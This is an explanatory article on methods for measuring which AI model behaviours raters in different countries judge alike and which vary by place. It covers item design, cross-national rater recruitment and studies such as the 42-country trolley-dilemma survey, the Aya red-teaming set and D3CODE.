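# Measuring which AI model behaviors are acceptable everywhere and which depend on the place

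## The task and the meanings of "universal"

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to what a user types. Its developer trains it to behave in certain ways, such as refusing some requests, answering others with a warning, and keeping a certain tone. One company usually offers the same model in many countries, but people in those countries do not all want the same behavior from it. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) notes that one society may condemn behavior that another accepts. Researchers therefore try to measure which model behaviors people judge alike everywhere and which they judge differently from place to place. Developers need to know this to decide where one rule is enough and where they need several.

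People in different countries agree about whether some texts are harmful and disagree about others. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write messages that might draw a harmful answer from a model. One message, in Spanish, was a question about how much of a household product would be enough for suicide. Almost anyone in any country will want a model to treat that message as dangerous. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) includes an angry comment about how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". None of the eight readers from one group of countries judged it harmful, but all five from another group did. Thirteen people are a very small sample, but the split is hard to overlook. If a developer either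 bans or permits such comments everywhere, it applies one group's judgment to the other.

The writers who worked for Aakanksha and colleagues labeled each of 7,419 messages "global" if they thought people everywhere would recognize the harm, and "local" if they thought a reader would need cultural or historical knowledge to grasp it. They labeled about a third of the messages local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. These labels are a useful starting point, but they record what the writers expected other people to think, and a message can be local without being disputed. For example, one Filipino message asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not receive an education. A reader in Norway may need to look up who the Badjao are, and may then condemn the message as firmly as any Filipino reader. Finding out whether the verdict changes with the place requires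 judgments from people in several countries.

### The basic terms

In such a study, raters, also called annotators, judge items. An item can be a principle ("the model should not mock religious beliefs"), a prompt (the message a user sends), or the model's response to a prompt. A locale is the place a judgment applies to, which can be a country, a region within a country, or a group of countries.

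A behavior belongs to the shared core if raters in every locale studied judge it the same way, within a stated tolerance. It belongs to the regional periphery if judgments differ between locales by more than noise and personal differences can explain. Many behaviors are undetermined, because too few people rated them or because the ratings vary too widely. A study without this third category will inadvertently assign them to the core or the periphery.

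These definitions depend heavily on the words "personal differences". *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research in which a person's country explained on average only 2 to 12% of the variation between individuals in how important they found various values. Two neighbors can easily differ more than two national averages do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) reports a similar objection to some older anthropology, which critics accuse of treating cultures as separate, uniform and unchanging when most contain many dissenters and influence one another. A statement about a locale therefore describes a distribution of opinions, and a developer cannot infer from it what any particular user there thinks.

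### What people accept, what the law allows, and what is right

People often confuse three questions about the church comment: whether people in a given place find it acceptable, whether the law there allows it, and whether writing it is in fact wrong.

Any combination of answers is possible. One country's courts may protect the comment as free expression even though most residents find it hurtful, and another country may keep a law against insulting religion that few residents still support. Researchers cannot answer the legal question from ratings and have to read the law in each jurisdiction.

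Ratings cannot settle the moral question either. Philosophers distinguish descriptive moral relativism, the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, from metaethical moral relativism, the claim that a moral judgment is true or justified only relative to some group. On the metaethical view, "polygamy is wrong" could be true relative to one society and false relative to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that the metaethical claim does not follow directly from the descriptive one, since people may be able to resolve a disagreement by reasoning. Agreement does not prove a moral judgment true either, because a whole population can share a mistake. How much moral authority agreement has is a separate question. A rating study can show only whether people agree, so it should report that "raters in these six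 countries rejected this response" rather than that "this response is wrong".

Raters asked whether a behavior is acceptable can report their own view or their guess about other people's. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants about harming one person to save five. Participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the act morally acceptable, and then how likely they would be to do it themselves. Both groups rated other people's approval higher than their own likelihood of acting, and the gap was wider among the Chinese participants. If a questionnaire asks about personal choice in one place and, through a loose translation, about public opinion in another, the difference between the answers may look like a difference between the places.

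### Four senses of "universal"

When someone calls a judgment universal, the claim may be any of the following.

- Near-unanimity: in every locale, almost all raters give the same judgment. The researchers choose the bar, for example 95%.
- A common majority: in every locale, more than half of the raters give the same judgment, though the minority may be large.
- A common ranking: raters in every locale put a set of cases in the same order, from most to least acceptable, but differ in how strongly they feel about them.
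- A common principle: people in every locale hold the same principle but apply it differently, so that they may reach opposite verdicts on the same item.

The invented ratings below show how an item can pass one of these tests and fail another. Each figure is the percentage of raters in one of three imaginary locales who judged a model's response unacceptable.

| The model's response | Locale A | Locale B | Locale C | At least 95% everywhere? | Majority everywhere? |
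|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a method of suicide | 98 | 97 | 99 | Yes | Yes |
| Jokes about a sacred text | 56 | 71 | 93 | No | Yes |
| Attacks a church in harsh words | 12 | 34 | 81 | No | No |
| Advises an adult to stop supporting a parent | 30 | 78 | 40 | No | No |

The joke about a sacred text counts as universally unacceptable if the test is a majority of raters in each locale, but not if the test is near-unanimity, since 44% of the raters in Locale A had no objection to it. A developer that forbids the joke everywhere can fairly cite a majority of raters in all three locales, but it should not claim that everyone agrees. In Locale A, 28 of the 50 raters (56%) objected, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%. That sample is too small to show whether most people in Locale A reject the joke, so once sampling error is considered, the item is undetermined under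 the majority test.

A ranking compares several items, so a single row can't have one. The suicide method, the joke and the attack on a church rank in the same order in every locale, although the attack on a church draws 12% disapproval in one and 81% in another. Suppose each locale forbids whatever more than half of its raters reject. Of these three responses, Locales A and B forbid the suicide method and the joke, and Locale C forbids all three. Locale C's list contains the shorter one, so a developer could serve all three places with a single scale and a local setting for strictness. Once the advice about a parent is included, no single scale works, because Locale B forbids the advice and allows the attack on the church, while Locale C does the reverse.

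A table of verdicts cannot show whether raters share a principle, because the principle lies in their reasons. Raters in all three locales might hold that a model should not encourage people to harm their families. Most raters in Locale B may think that ending support for a parent does such harm, while most in Locale A may picture a parent with a good pension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a standard reply to claims of deep moral disagreement: people may share a value but apply it in different circumstances, or may disagree only about the facts. It adds that anyone who offers this reply must still show that it is the best explanation of the particular disagreement.

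For direct evidence, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a given value mattered. The study covered 23 values. For "protecting the environment", 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, against 3% of the Indians. In a second study, 677 students in Brazil and the United Kingdom were shown the examples and picked the value that each one promoted. The Brazilians reliably chose the intended value for 94 of 138 examples and the British for 110 of 137, so people could often recognize examples they would not have thought of themselves. These results give modest support for a common principle. Only two examples in the first study differed between countries by more than 50 percentage points, answers varied a great deal within each country, and the Indian answers were often hard to interpret.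 Hanel and colleagues also mention a case closer to what a model has to handle. In an earlier study, people in Turkey valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. If a developer instructs its model to "respect equality", people in both places could approve of the instruction, but people in one of them could disapprove of the model's behavior.

### A common ranking in 42 countries

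The best-known evidence for a common ranking comes from research on moral dilemmas. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 70,000 people's responses to three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one.

In Switch, a man can divert a vehicle away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track curves back toward the five, who survive only because that person's body stops the vehicle. In Footbridge, the man must push a large person off a bridge into the vehicle's path to save the five. Unlike in Switch, the death in Footbridge is the means of rescue rather than a side effect, and the man must directly use physical force on the victim. Loop falls between the two because it requires no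 such force, and many people find it hard to say whether the man intends the death or merely foresees it.

Between June 2017 and March 2019, the researchers collected the answers through the Moral Machine, a popular website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Visitors saw the three dilemmas in random order, with pictures and text in one of ten languages, and answered "What should the man in blue do?" The researchers inferred each visitor's country from their IP address. They kept only people who had answered all three dilemmas and only countries with at least 200 such people.

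In every one of the 42 countries, visitors chose the sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. Averaged across countries, the shares were 81%, 72% and 51%. But the shares varied substantially between countries, and visitors from the United States were much more willing to sacrifice one person than visitors from China or Japan. Awad and colleagues warn against treating this gap as the difference between East and West, because the United States is among the most willing of the Western countries, and China and Japan are among the least willing of the Eastern ones. Asian countries also differed widely among themselves. A study of model ratings that uses two countries to represent two halves of the world risks the same error.

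Among countries with large samples, the gap between Switch and Loop was small and similar from country to country. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large and varied more among these countries, which suggests that culture strongly affects how people see pushing someone off the bridge.

The researchers tried to explain the levels with relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with data, it correlated with willingness to sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation), and the link remained after they controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. Other research had found that people have less trust in someone who endorses the sacrifice, and the researchers proposed that losing trust matters more where people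 cannot easily replace their friends. This explanation is plausible, but the research on trust came from Western societies, and a correlation between countries cannot show that mobility causes the judgments. Most of the effect also came from the few Asian countries in the analysis.

Three cases can be ordered in only six ways, so agreement on one order is a much weaker test of whether a ranking is "universal" than agreement on the order of a hundred model responses would be. The sample was also far from representative. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who filled in an optional survey, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had a college education. Countries may agree partly because the people who visit such a website are similar.

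Later work supports part of the pattern. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) covers 45 countries and reports that personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in every cultural cluster. Evidence that force and intention interact in the same way everywhere was inconclusive outside the West. Jiang and Harvey again found more support for the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge in both England and China, though Chinese participants were less willing than English ones to act in Switch. They point out that Awad and colleagues offer no evidence for their suggestion that the common order comes from basic cognitive processes.

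The greatest gap is among people who do not take online surveys. In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) gave similar dilemmas to Mayangna and Miskito villagers in Nicaragua, who accepted the sacrifice more often than previously studied populations did. Unlike people studied elsewhere, the villagers did not tend to judge a harmful act more severely than a harmful failure to act. Winking and Koster also describe earlier research among the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, who rarely chose the sacrifice. The researchers who studied the Yali attributed this largely to fear that the victim's relatives would take revenge. If they are right, counting verdicts alone would wrongly suggest a difference of principle, because many Yali participants were weighing consequences just as a person who pulls the switch does, but in a place where the killing has further consequences.

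### The World Values Survey and the cultural map

Most language-model research that compares countries groups them using the World Values Survey (WVS), which has asked people in many countries about their social, political, moral and cultural values in repeated rounds, called waves, since the early 1980s. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports that the most recent completed wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and that the survey appeals to AI researchers because it lets them compare a model's answers with the spread of human answers in each country. But the survey asks about life in general, and *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) calls such surveys imperfect proxies for what people want from a particular AI system.

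The Inglehart-Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based on a selection of World Values Survey (WVS) questions, places each country on two scales. The first runs from traditional to secular values and reflects how large a role religion plays. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and, according to the description accompanying the *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), reflects how free people are from family obligations when they plan their lives. Researchers group the countries into cultural zones, which follow shared values and history more than geography (the Philippines falls in the Latin American zone). They also use a coarser grouping of four cultural quadrants, including the two whose raters disagreed about the church comment.

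### The steps of the work

A study that separates the shared core from the regional periphery proceeds in this order:

1. Items. The researchers choose the behaviors to test and turn each one into a principle, prompt or response that a rater can judge.
2. Raters. They recruit people in several locales and make sure that the question means the same thing in each language.
3. Analysis. They estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the items, from individual raters and from the locales.
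4. Sorting. They apply a stated test, such as near-unanimity or a common majority, and place each item in the shared core, in the regional periphery or among the undetermined items.
5. Checks. They compare the result with outside evidence such as the WVS, and test whether it holds with other raters, other wordings and at a later date.
6. Rules. The developer, or whoever else has the authority, decides what the model will do everywhere and what a local version may change.

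## Choosing the behaviors and writing the test items

Before collecting ratings, researchers decide how to present each behavior to raters and where to get the test items. Either decision can change a behavior's classification from acceptable everywhere to dependent on the place, or hide a disagreement completely.

### Principle, prompt, response or ranking

Suppose a woman asks a model, "My husband wants to take a second wife. What should I consider before I answer him?" Some countries permit polygyny (the marriage of one man to several women), and others criminalize it. Researchers can ask raters to judge the model's behavior at four levels.

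At the level of principle, raters judge a general rule, such as "the model should respect the user's family customs". One principle covers thousands of conversations, and a developer can copy it into a written policy. But, as with "respect equality", people can approve of the same rule while picturing different behavior. For example, one rater may think of wedding food while another thinks of taking a second wife.

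At the prompt level, raters see only the woman's message and say whether a model should answer it. This shows which requests people consider off limits, but not what they want an answer to say. Raters may also judge polygyny, or the husband, instead of the model. Someone who thinks polygyny is wrong could mark the message as harmful but still not object to an answer that explains the wife's legal rights.

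A single response gives raters something definite to accept or reject, and it is the closest to what users will see. But a verdict covers everything in the text, including its tone, length and facts. Raters in one locale might reject an answer because it treats a second marriage as a reasonable option, while raters in another might reject it because it does not mention religious duties. To find out which feature matters, researchers need versions of the response that differ in only one respect.

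In a ranking, raters put several responses in order of preference. One response might list practical questions about money and housing, another might give religious guidance on treating wives fairly, a third might advise the woman to refuse, and a fourth might decline to discuss the matter. A ranking can reveal a difference between locales even when raters everywhere would tolerate all four. But a rater's first choice may be the least bad of four unacceptable responses, so a ranking doesn't show which ones are acceptable. Researchers can learn this by also asking raters to mark every response they find unacceptable.

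The invented figures below show how one behavior can look shared at two levels and regional at the other two.

| What raters judge | Locale A | Locale B |
|---|---|---|
| Principle: approve of respecting the user's family customs | 90% | 93% |
| Prompt: agree that the model should answer | 88% | 90% |
| Response: accept the answer that advises her to refuse | 71% | 24% |
| Ranking: put the religious guidance first | 12% | 58% |

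For most studies, a single response is the best basic item, because the developer has to decide which responses to allow. Principles are still worth including, partly because comparing the same raters' verdicts on principles and on single responses helps test how stable those verdicts are.

### Labels from local authors

One way to find behaviors whose acceptability may depend on the place is to ask native speakers to write the prompts, as Aakanksha and colleagues did in 2024 for the Aya red-teaming set. ("Red-teaming" means trying to provoke harmful output to find a model's weaknesses.) The writers worked from a list of nine categories of harm. The set has between 782 and 1,009 prompts in each of eight languages: English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino.

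The set has two definitions of "global" and "local" that do not match. In the paper, a harm is local if a reader needs cultural or historical knowledge to grasp it. On the form, the writers marked whether the prompt, or the content it might generate, was "universally harmful" or harmful only in specific cultures or languages. The question about the Badjao is local by the paper's definition but probably universal by the form's. The form also had writers judge the prompt and the answer together, although a harmless prompt can have a harmful answer.

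The examples in the writers' guidelines widen the category further. The guidelines call a question about the best way to consume marijuana local because consuming it is legal in many countries. In another example, a mother calls her child a "little monkey", which is affectionate in some languages and very offensive in Persian. "Local" can therefore refer to a difference in background knowledge, in law or in the meaning of a word, none of which is the same as a difference in what people accept. The guidelines also warn that many submissions had incorrectly answered the question of whether an item is local.

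Clearer instructions would help, but a label would still be one writer's guess about other countries. The large gap between the Arabic and Filipino shares of local prompts is also hard to interpret. It may reflect real differences in how specific the harms are to each culture, but the two groups of writers may also have chosen different subjects or understood the form differently.

It is therefore best to treat a label as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by showing a sample of the prompts to raters in several countries. Suppose the ratings differed by country for 8% of the prompts labeled global and 35% of those labeled local. Since the writers labeled 66% of the prompts global and 34% local, the ratings would differ by country for 0.66 × 8% + 0.34 × 35%, or about 17%, of the whole set, which is half the share labeled local.

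A training experiment by Aakanksha and colleagues gives some reason to expect a figure below 34%. They trained one version of a model only on examples derived from local prompts and another only on examples derived from global prompts. Training on the local examples reduced harmful answers to global prompts by 78%, while training on the global examples reduced them by 66%. This result would be expected if many local prompts contained familiar harms with local details, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

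### Items built from local norms

Researchers can also start from a written account of what people in a country consider proper. For *NORMAD*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn etiquette entries for 75 countries into short stories. The entries came from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on community interviews and review by experts and religious leaders. For each country and topic, the model wrote three stories in which someone follows a norm, three in which someone breaks one, and three to which the country's norms do not apply. After automatic checks, 2,633 stories remained. In one, a man eagerly finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party. The story is labeled "not acceptable" for Egypt, where the norm is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance.

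A model then judges the story given either the relevant rule of thumb, the country's name and a broad value such as respect for the host, or the country's name alone. This distinguishes a model that does not know a norm from one that knows it but cannot apply it.

The correct answer comes from the Cultural Atlas, not from a poll of Egyptians. Rao and colleagues paid workers in the United States, Mexico and India to check 300 of the stories, and the workers endorsed 84% of the points they checked. In a much smaller test, three graduate students each from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country, and their majority verdict matched the label about 92% of the time. That is encouraging for those three countries but is little evidence about the other 72. All the stories are in English, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas describes only each country's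 dominant norms.

People may also know a norm and not mind when someone breaks it. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that people judging scenarios set in their own country often recognized the cultural expectation but were more willing to choose the personal option over it than when the scenario was set in a culturally distant country. An outsider who writes test items from a guidebook may therefore mistake a norm that local people consider negotiable for a firm rule.

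Because the stories contain no place names, researchers could also show the one about the empty plate to raters in Egypt, Mexico and Germany and ask each group whether the man's behavior was acceptable. They would then use the Atlas only for the hypothesis and measure acceptability from the raters' answers.

However, users rarely ask about etiquette directly. They are more likely to ask for help with a task and mention the sensitive detail in passing. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a cultural test around such cases for ten countries: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. They produced the items for each country as follows.

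1. A language model with web search proposed sensitivities in six categories: gifts and symbols, food, death and mourning, everyday conduct, hierarchy, and laws that a visitor might break by accident.
2. A second model filtered the proposals, two native speakers ranked the rest, and the researchers kept 20.
3. For each sensitivity, a model wrote scenarios in which someone asks for help with a larger task and unknowingly plans to break the norm. In Türkiye, for example, where many people consider it disrespectful to throw bread away, the plan to discard bread is one small detail of a longer request.
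4. After another automatic check, the native speakers chose the five best scenarios for each sensitivity, which made 100 per country.

Every native speaker had lived in the country for at least 15 years and had a university degree. Two educated people can recognize a made-up taboo, but they cannot show how common a real one is in the rest of the country.

Choi and colleagues tested ten leading models on the scenarios and on short, direct questions about the same sensitivities. On average, the models recognized the problem in 83.2% of the direct questions but only 49.9% of the longer scenarios, and every model did worse on the scenarios. A study that used only direct questions would have greatly overestimated how often these models notice a local norm in ordinary use.

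Recognition rates also varied between countries, from 38% in India to 70% in the United States. Each country has its own scenarios, so harder items may explain part of this gap. The test also doesn't establish what users want. Some people in Türkiye might appreciate a remark about the bread, and others might find it patronizing. To find out, researchers would have to ask Turkish raters to compare a response that only helps with the task with one that also mentions the bread.

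### Offering raters responses that really differ

That comparison works only if the responses differ in a way that matters to raters, and those from current models often do not. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that speaks of their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every response they see is secular, the raters' choices cannot show this difference, however many people take part.

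Zhang and colleagues first measured the size of the problem. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and chose the best of four responses to each. One response was a model's ordinary answer. The researchers selected the other three to vary along one dimension of values, usually one of the two scales of the Inglehart-Welzel map, with one near each end and one in between. They then ran 21 models, all available by early 2025, on the same prompts and placed their answers on the same scales.

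People's choices spread widely over both scales in all five countries, but nearly all the models' answers in English fell in one corner, toward secular and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the models covered only 41% of people's preferences. They counted a person as covered if that person scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring model.

The 41% figure calls for some caution because it leaves out every case in which a participant chose the ordinary answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. So each person's position on a scale rests on only about three to five choices. Someone who made four choices at random would have a 37% chance of landing in the top or bottom quarter of the scale, so part of the spread among people must be noise. The 21 models' positions are averages over many more answers, which makes the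 models look more uniform by comparison.

Another measurement by Zhang and colleagues does not have this weakness. They drew four independent answers from a model in the usual way and checked whether at least one expressed traditional values. On average, only 15% of the sets of four included such an answer, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Sampling words more randomly did not reliably help.

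Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of response makes a similar one less likely to appear in the same set. They used it to collect the Community Alignment dataset:

1. The researchers prepared 1,146 prompts in English, and professional translators put them into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.
2. They instructed a single model to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values". Each had to make sense without the others and could not announce whose perspective it took.
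3. For the opening message of a conversation, they combined three such responses with one ordinary answer. For later messages, they used four diverse responses.
4. The rater chose the response that best fitted their own opinion and then wrote the next message, for two to four rounds in all. Raters also started conversations with prompts of their own.

With diverse responses, 60% of sets included a traditional answer, up from 15%, and 53% included a survival-oriented one, up from 30%. Training results improved too. Zhang and colleagues tried to make a small Llama model give more traditional answers, using another model to pick the most traditional candidate in each set. When the candidates came from ordinary sampling, the retrained model beat the original in 49% of comparisons, no better than chance. It won 56% with candidates from 21 models, and 81% with negatively correlated candidates from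 a single model.

The finished dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same item. However, the variety in the responses depends on a model's estimate of which values people hold. In a pilot study with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues also let participants write the response they would have liked. A study of regional differences should include this step, because a model may never produce the answer that people in a particular locale want.

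### Why the regional share depends on the items

In the five-country survey, people differed a great deal within each country, but the two scales of the Inglehart-Welzel map did not explain differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. They also left out of the translations some prompts that did not fit other countries, such as a question about the SAT, an American university entrance test. When they generated prompts for Community Alignment, they excluded politics, health, hate speech, human rights and other subjects. These precautions are sensible, but they remove many of the questions on which countries are most likely to disagree.

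Safety datasets have the opposite slant. Saakyan and colleagues estimated that roughly 10% of the items in the sets they examined were culturally sensitive, meaning that raters from one cultural quadrant would probably judge them unsafe while those from the other quadrants would not. Those sets consist largely of material such as toxic comments, stereotypes and conversations likely to raise safety concerns, so the estimate does not apply to everything people ask a chatbot.

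The choice of topics can change the result considerably, even within one dataset. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) divides pairs of a nationality and a stereotype into the 20% on which raters disagreed most and the remaining 80%. Negative traits were 2.83 times as common in the high-disagreement group as in the rest, so a pair with a negative trait had about a 41% chance of being in that group (0.2 × 2.83 / (0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8)), twice the overall rate. These disagreements are between individual raters, not countries, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

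To correct for the choice of topics, researchers need to know how common each topic is in real use. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 3.9% of about 4.3 million chatbot conversations were political. Users took a political stance in 11.6% of those, or about one in 220 of all conversations. The political share ranged from 3.3% to 18.7% across the three collections of conversations, so a developer should measure its own traffic.

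Suppose that locales really disagree about 30% of responses on politics, 15% of those on family and religion, and 1% of all others, and that family and religion make up 10% of conversations. These figures are invented, except for the two political shares. The table shows what four studies would find if they differed only in their mix of items.

| Mix of items | Regional share found |
|---|---|
| Politics only | 30% |
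| Equal numbers from the three groups | 15% |
| Ordinary use, with 18.7% politics | 7.8% |
| Ordinary use, with 3.9% politics | 3.5% |

All four studies would be correct about their own items. But a researcher who picked items for controversy could not work out the share in ordinary use from the result, because those items don't show how often users raise controversial subjects or how much people disagree about other subjects.

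### A sampling plan for ordinary use

Researchers can still include many contested items as long as they know how likely each item was to enter the sample, as they would under the following plan.

1. Define the population, for example all conversations with a product in one month in the locales under study. Decide whether each locale counts equally or in proportion to its traffic.
2. Draw several thousand conversations at random and sort them by topic. The counts give each topic's share of use.
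3. Draw test items at random within each topic, and take extra items from topics where disagreement seems likely.
4. Pair each prompt with the response that the model actually gives. Deliberately diverse responses are for learning what people would prefer, and they would inflate this estimate.
5. Keep prompts from local authors and items built from norms in a separate set. They can uncover regional behaviors that a random sample would miss, but nobody knows how often users would raise them.
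6. Ask raters in every locale to judge the same items, and sort the items by the chosen test.
7. Multiply the regional share in each topic by that topic's share of use, and add the results.

With the invented figures above, a study might test 200 responses on politics, 200 on family and religion, and 400 on everything else, and find about 60, 30 and 4 regional items respectively. The unweighted share of regional items is 94 out of 800, or 12%. The weighted share is 0.039 × 30% + 0.10 × 15% + 0.861 × 1%, or 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2.5% to 4.5%.

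About 70% of the uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from the 400 ordinary items, because they represent 86% of all conversations. A small error on these items affects the total more than a large error on political items, which is a reason not to economize on them even though hardly anyone disputes them. Undetermined items also need to be weighted by their share of conversations. If the ratings left 40 of the 400 ordinary items undetermined, those items alone would represent 8.6% of conversations, more than twice the estimated regional share.

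## Recruiting raters in several countries and asking them the same question

Once researchers have their items, they need people in several countries to judge them. The language models that Saakyan and colleagues tested could not reliably replace these raters, and existing ratings are seldom enough. The team searched papers from the main conferences on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and fairness, and followed the citations of well-known safety datasets. Of 1,062 candidate records, only eight gave both demographic information about the raters, such as age and gender, and geographic information, such as country of birth. The search terms ("culture", "dataset" and "safety") also match papers that contain no ratings, so these counts don't show what share of safety datasets lack the information. But eight is still very few, and none of them balanced its raters by both cultural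 background and the standard demographics.

For *D3CODE* (2024), the largest of these studies, Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries and asked each person how offensive they found 40 English comments from social media. The researchers had to settle nearly every question that anyone planning a new study will face, so D3CODE makes a good worked example.

### Which countries

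Davani and colleagues divided the world into eight regions and chose two to four countries from each. They wanted cultural variety but could only use countries that their recruitment platform reached. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) covers eight of the countries with the most Facebook users, because it studies harm on Facebook. A developer can similarly start with the countries where most of its users live.

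A study that makes claims about regions needs several countries in each region. In D3CODE, raters in China gave an average score below 0.6 on a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive), well below most other countries. If China had been the only East Asian country, the researchers might have reported that East Asians are hard to offend. They suggest that the score may reflect Chinese norms about language or an unusual group of raters, since two thirds of them were between 30 and 50. The regional differences remained when the researchers left China out.

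### Who belongs to a country

A rater may be born in one country, live in another and hold the passport of a third. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries but living in 38.

When a dataset records several of these facts, Saakyan and colleagues prefer the country of birth or of longest residence to the country of current residence, because recent immigrants may not have absorbed local norms. They also prefer country of birth to nationality, because people with two passports may report whichever earns them more on crowd-work sites. This order makes sense for studying culture, but a developer that sets rules by the user's location should sample by current residence, because it has to serve everyone who lives there, including recent immigrants. Asking raters for all four facts, and how long they have lived where they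 are, is easy, yet only two of the eight datasets report birth, residence and nationality together.

The rule for who counts as a rater from a country matters most in small studies. *DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, 2025) accepted volunteers from Nigeria and India if they had spent no more than five years abroad. Four of the six people chosen were living outside their country of birth.

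### Quotas, panels and the people they miss

A quota sets how many raters of each kind a study recruits. In each region, Davani and colleagues limited men and women to 60% each, and people aged 18 to 30 to 60%. They also wanted at least 15% of raters to be aged 50 or over, but reached only 13% in Latin America and 10% in Sub-Saharan Africa.

These quotas applied to regions, so the mix within a single country could be very lopsided. In Japan, 70% of the raters were men and 49% were 50 or over. In Ghana, 74% were in the youngest group and fewer than 4% (about six people) were 50 or over. Comparing Japan with Ghana would largely mean comparing older people with younger ones, and no statistical adjustment can recover the views of older Ghanaians from six of them. Comparing countries requires quotas for each country.

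Quotas also don't make a sample representative. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for example because researchers draw addresses at random. Most studies of AI instead use online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys for pay. Panels are quick and cheap, but they leave out people without a device, an internet connection or spare time, and so tend to miss the poor and the old. A quota can correct the share of women but not a difference that nobody measured, such as how comfortable panel members are with technology. The usual formula for a margin of error assumes a random sample, so applying it to panel results is risky. Jiang and colleagues, for example, calculated a margin of 7 percentage points for about 200 people in India.

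Representative samples are harder to get outside rich countries, as Kirk and colleagues show. The panel company Prolific could supply samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender only for the United Kingdom and the United States. For the rest of the world, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate country studies and set quotas to give each region similar weight, but their full sample still leaned toward white, Western and educated people. A reasonable compromise is to use panels everywhere and give a small subset of the items to a probability sample in one or two countries. The gap between the two sets of answers roughly indicates how far off the panel results may be.

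### One language or several

If everyone reads the items in English, the text is identical everywhere, but only people who know English can take part. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported a high level of English. In many countries, such people have had more schooling and seen more foreign media than others there, so an English-only study may understate the differences between countries. Translating the items lets more people take part but changes the text. Jiang and colleagues had their survey professionally translated into the main language of each country. For India they used Hindi, although hundreds of millions of Indians speak other languages.

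D3CODE produced one odd result about language. Raters could answer "I do not understand this message", and one might expect people who learned English as a second language to use this option most. In fact, raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose it for about 6% of comments, against 4% in the Indian region, 3% in Latin America and the Arab countries, and 2% in East Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. (Western Europe included Germany and the Netherlands as well as the United Kingdom.)

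Davani and colleagues suggest that using English items may be related to these rates, but they did not test an explanation. People who had to claim excellent English to enter a paid study may be reluctant to admit that they don't understand a comment. Native speakers may also be quicker to notice that a comment makes no sense without the conversation around it. If the first explanation is right, some of the offensiveness scores from the other regions are guesses. A new study could check this by asking raters to restate a few comments in their own words.

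The researchers removed these answers before the rest of their analysis, as most studies would. This is defensible, but it meant some regions lost two or three times as many judgments as others, probably on the most confusing comments.

### Crossed designs, nested designs and raters per item

In a crossed design, raters from every locale judge the same items. D3CODE divided its 4,554 comments into sets of 35. Each person rated one set plus five control questions, 40 items in all, and at least three people from each region rated each set. If Brazilians score a set higher than Australians do, differences in the comments cannot be the reason, because both groups read the same ones.

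In a nested design, raters in each locale judge their own set of items. This allows local material that would mean nothing elsewhere, but a difference between locales may then come from the items rather than the raters. Choi and colleagues wrote a separate set of scenarios for each country, so their scenarios have this weakness.

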